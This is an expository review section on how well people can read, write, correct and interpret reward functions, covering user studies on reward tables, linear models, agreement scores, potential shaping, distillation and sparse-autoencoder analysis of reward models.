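People can usually tell what behaviour a small reward table will produce. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people a table of scores for a robot or a self-driving car. One entry might give 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase. An action's reward was the sum of its scores for all the facts that were true at the time, so the table defined an additive reward. Participants chose which of three videos showed the behaviour the table would produce, and were right 91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The tables covered only six or seven facts and four or five actions, and the tasks involved no randomness.

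Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah compared many ways of explaining rewards in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When a reward had more features, participants reported a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Showing them the full reward directly worked well at every size but added to their workload. Summaries that grouped features were the next best option and reduced the workload when the reward was complex. Sanneman's thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), reports the same trade-off and adds that the right grouping depends on the task and the user.

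In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) varied the size of a summary separately from its accuracy. Participants saw a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. A coloured map summarised the grid as one to eight regions, much as a reward tree gives one value to each leaf. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards. Others used the same number of regions but grouped squares by row or column, which made them less accurate. After studying a map, participants ranked features by importance and planned the route with the highest total reward.

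The researchers analysed 45 of the 51 participants. On a grid with random rewards, the correlation between a map's error and participants' scores was −0.83 for the ranking and −0.68 for the route. Workload rose with the number of regions, with a correlation of 0.53. On a grid whose rewards changed smoothly, error was again strongly correlated with scores, but the correlation between the number of regions and workload was weak and not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 47 people, the rewards depended on colours. Less accurate summaries again led to worse rankings but had no significant effect on the routes.

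These results matter most when a simple picture approximates a more complicated reward. If a robot is trained on a reward tree with eight leaves, a drawing of that tree describes the reward exactly, although the tree may still misrepresent what people want.

### Noticing errors

The largest test of whether people catch a readable model's mistakes used a model of apartment prices rather than a reward model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 people for four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions.

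The simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first two experiments, people who saw these weights were best at guessing what the model would predict, which supports the first premise. But on ordinary apartments they followed the predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model that was hidden from them. On average, both groups would have done better by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

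The model did not account for the interaction between the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, so it overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. A third bathroom, for example, adds little to the value of a one-bedroom apartment. The researchers used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people would correct the error.

| Participants | Change in the set-up | Effect of showing the weights |
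|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Original experiment | People corrected the error less |
| 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | People corrected the error less |
| 1,000 | People estimated all prices before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 800 | Half saw a warning about the unusual layout | People corrected the error less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. People studying the weights may have overlooked the strange layout, and the warning drew their attention back to it. Consistent with this, people who saw all eight weights made the worst predictions in the first two experiments.

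Yet the researchers had designed the test by reading the model. They saw the large weight on bathrooms and realised that extra bathrooms would lead to absurd prices, which they say would have been harder to discover if the model had been hidden. Reading the weights helped the researchers look for inputs that would break the model, but it didn't help participants judge one apartment after another. Someone who checks a reward before training is more like the researchers, so the experiments probably understate what careful inspection can find. But they suggest that a visible reward gives little protection if people only glance at it while supervising a system.

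### Choosing a correction

Writing a reward is harder than reading one. Rani and colleagues asked another 15 people to watch a video and fill in a table of scores that would produce the behaviour it showed. In 53% of cases, the table produced different behaviour.

Experts have this difficulty too. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights of a linear reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The participants read a description and simplified code for each feature and watched 15 pairs of clips to learn which landings an expert preferred. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new total reward for every clip. Five worked with this information alone. Systems trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts on average, with a standard error of 20 percentage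 points. With five people, a standard error that large is possible only if one reward succeeded nearly every time and the other four almost never did.

The other six participants also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert. Without ties, it is

score = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

so a reward that ranks 12 of the 15 pairs correctly scores 0.6. Their rewards led to successful landings in 63% of attempts, and they reported a lower workload. The hypothesis class did not cause the failures, because the game's standard reward is a weighted sum of the same eight features. Participants in the first group could see every weight and every misranked pair, but most of them still could not find weights that worked.

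In an earlier experiment, reported in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between finished rewards. The practitioners picked a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often when they saw the agreement score than when they saw the rewards alone. The score requires only a reward's outputs and some human comparisons, so a designer could use it just as well with a neural network.

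People can also correct a reward without setting any numbers. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had 12 people teach a robot arm to carry a mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. The robot had learned a linear reward from demonstrations that neglected one of these goals, and it asked for three more demonstrations. Depending on the condition, it gave no reason, first showed its current behaviour, or named the feature it was unsure about.

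After the robot named the neglected feature, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst path to the best. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no reason and by 0.016 when it showed its behaviour. The differences were statistically significant but small. Part of the gain may come from the learning method, which gave the named feature extra influence when learning from the new demonstrations. The explanation was also always correct, because the researchers had chosen the neglected feature. In practice, the robot would have to find it by checking which features varied most between demonstrations. In simulations, this worked almost as well as giving the robot the correct feature.

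The study shows that named features can help even if nobody reads the weights. A robot can ask about "distance to the laptop" only if its designers can identify that quantity in the reward. But the robot, rather than the person, found the problem and decided what to ask.

### When one weight covers several contexts

A linear reward can mislead even a careful reader, because each weight averages over every context in the data. In the stove example, the owner does not mind having the robot near the stove when it is cold but minds a great deal when it is hot. The additive reward's weight on nearness was −0.19, −1.05 or −2.65, depending on how many of the comparisons involved a hot stove. Someone who read −1.05 might wrongly conclude that the owner mildly dislikes having the robot near the stove whether it is hot or cold.

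The reader may then make the wrong repair. Suppose the robot loses 0.5 points for taking a detour around the stove. With a penalty of 1.05 for being near the stove, it takes the detour even when the stove is cold. If the owner lowers the penalty to 0.4, the robot takes the short route past the cold stove, but also past the hot one. The penalty applies equally to hot and cold stoves, so no value of it will make the robot avoid only the hot one. The owner has to realise that the reward needs another term, "near and hot", which nothing in the list of weights suggests. In the Moral Machine data, Agrawal and colleagues found the missing terms by comparing the simple model with a neural network.

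Weights can also mislead when features tend to occur together. The eight-feature house-price model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which partly offset its weight on bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants may have found this confusing or thought it was a mistake. Changing the weight to positive would have made the predictions worse.

### When readable models lose no accuracy

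A designer may not have to give up accuracy to make a reward readable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether defendants in a Florida county would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

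Rudin supports this by arguing that many datasets have a large set of different models that predict almost equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Later work by Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues links noisier data to larger sets of good models. People's choices are noisy, so this should favour simple reward models. In the kidney allocation data, a weighted sum predicted people's choices about as accurately as anything else did, which fits the argument well.

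The argument depends on having meaningful features, and a chatbot's replies do not come with any. It also concerns average accuracy on the available data. Equally accurate models can disagree on cases unlike those in the data, which may hardly matter if a model only makes predictions about similar cases. It matters more for a reward model because training may lead a system to the cases where the models disagree, such as the untried cup of tea with milk and lemon.

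Having many good models to choose from also makes each one harder to interpret. Suppose every taxi trip in the data takes two minutes per mile. These three rewards then give every trip the same value:

- −0.4 × minutes
- −0.8 × miles
- −0.2 × minutes − 0.4 × miles

All three rewards are short and readable. Someone who saw only the first would conclude that passengers care about time, while someone who saw only the second would conclude that they care about distance. In a traffic jam, the rewards would lead to different routes.

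### Explaining a flexible reward afterwards

A designer can instead train a neural network and explain it later. Rudin objects that any explanation simpler than the network must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it in every case would be the network itself. A designer can avoid this problem by turning the learned reward into a simpler but equivalent one before plotting it. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) describe this method, developed by Erik Jenner and Adam Gleave, in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*.

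A standard way to produce an equivalent reward is potential shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a corridor has squares numbered 0 to 4 and later rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). A learned reward gives 1 point for each step forward, −1 for each step back, and 10 more for reaching square 4. Setting Φ(s) = −s cancels the points for individual steps and leaves only the 10, so a reader can see that the reward is for reaching the end. Every route from square 0 to square 4 loses 4 points, so their ranking stays the same.

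This explanation is exact only for some purposes. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) prove that, for tasks without a fixed end, potential shaping preserves all rankings only among behaviours that share a distribution of starting states. If people compared clips that began in different states, the simplified reward may predict their answers differently from the original. The method also cannot make a complicated preference simple. For a chatbot reward that scores whole replies, it can remove little more than a constant for each prompt.

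In distillation, the designer has the reward network score many outcomes, then trains a decision tree to approximate those scores. The network can score outcomes that nobody has compared, so the tree need not be short of training data. But the tree is still limited by its hypothesis class, and a small tree will approximate a sum of many features badly.

A designer can measure a distilled tree's faithfulness by comparing its scores with the network's on new outcomes. If the system continues to optimise the network, the comparison should include outcomes that the trained system produces. The designer could also train the system on the tree itself. The tree would then describe the goal exactly, but the reward would again be restricted to preferences that the tree can represent.

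Other methods inspect the network directly. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Eric Michaud and others that used altered examples and saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of the input, to examine rewards learned for simple grid worlds and Atari games. The learned rewards tended to rely on accidental properties of the environment. Again, the researchers found these errors themselves and did not test whether other people could find them.

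*SAFER* applies sparse autoencoders to reward models built on small versions of Llama 3. Its autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time. To find those related to safety, the researchers gave each feature a score:

score = (activity in preferred replies − activity in rejected replies) / (total activity + constant)

GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32. In a separate check on 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating on a five-point scale over 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

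The researchers used the 32 features to rank the training comparisons by how strongly they seemed to teach safety. When they reversed the labels of a small number of top-ranked comparisons and trained new reward models, performance on safety tests fell greatly, with little effect on ordinary chat. Removing the lowest-ranked comparisons improved safety performance. The features therefore contain useful information about the training data. The experiment is weaker evidence of how the original reward model reaches its scores, because the researchers changed the data for new models rather than the features inside the original. The features also come from three quarters of the way through the network, and later layers can combine them in ways that the features' labels do not describe.

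A reader who relies only on a feature's label could easily get the direction of its score wrong. GPT-4o described the feature with the largest score as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its reported score is 0.59, which under the formula means the feature was more active in the preferred replies, the opposite of what the description suggests. The feature may also respond to refusals that name the harm, or the score may be missing a minus sign.

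Even a perfect account of a reward model would not show what a chatbot had learned from it. Marks and colleagues therefore use autoencoder features from inside the trained chatbot to estimate the feedback signal it has learned, then compare the estimate with the true feedback. For example, the chatbot might treat "precious" as a negative word although the true feedback for it was positive. A person who read only the reward would miss this error, because the mistake is in what the chatbot learned.
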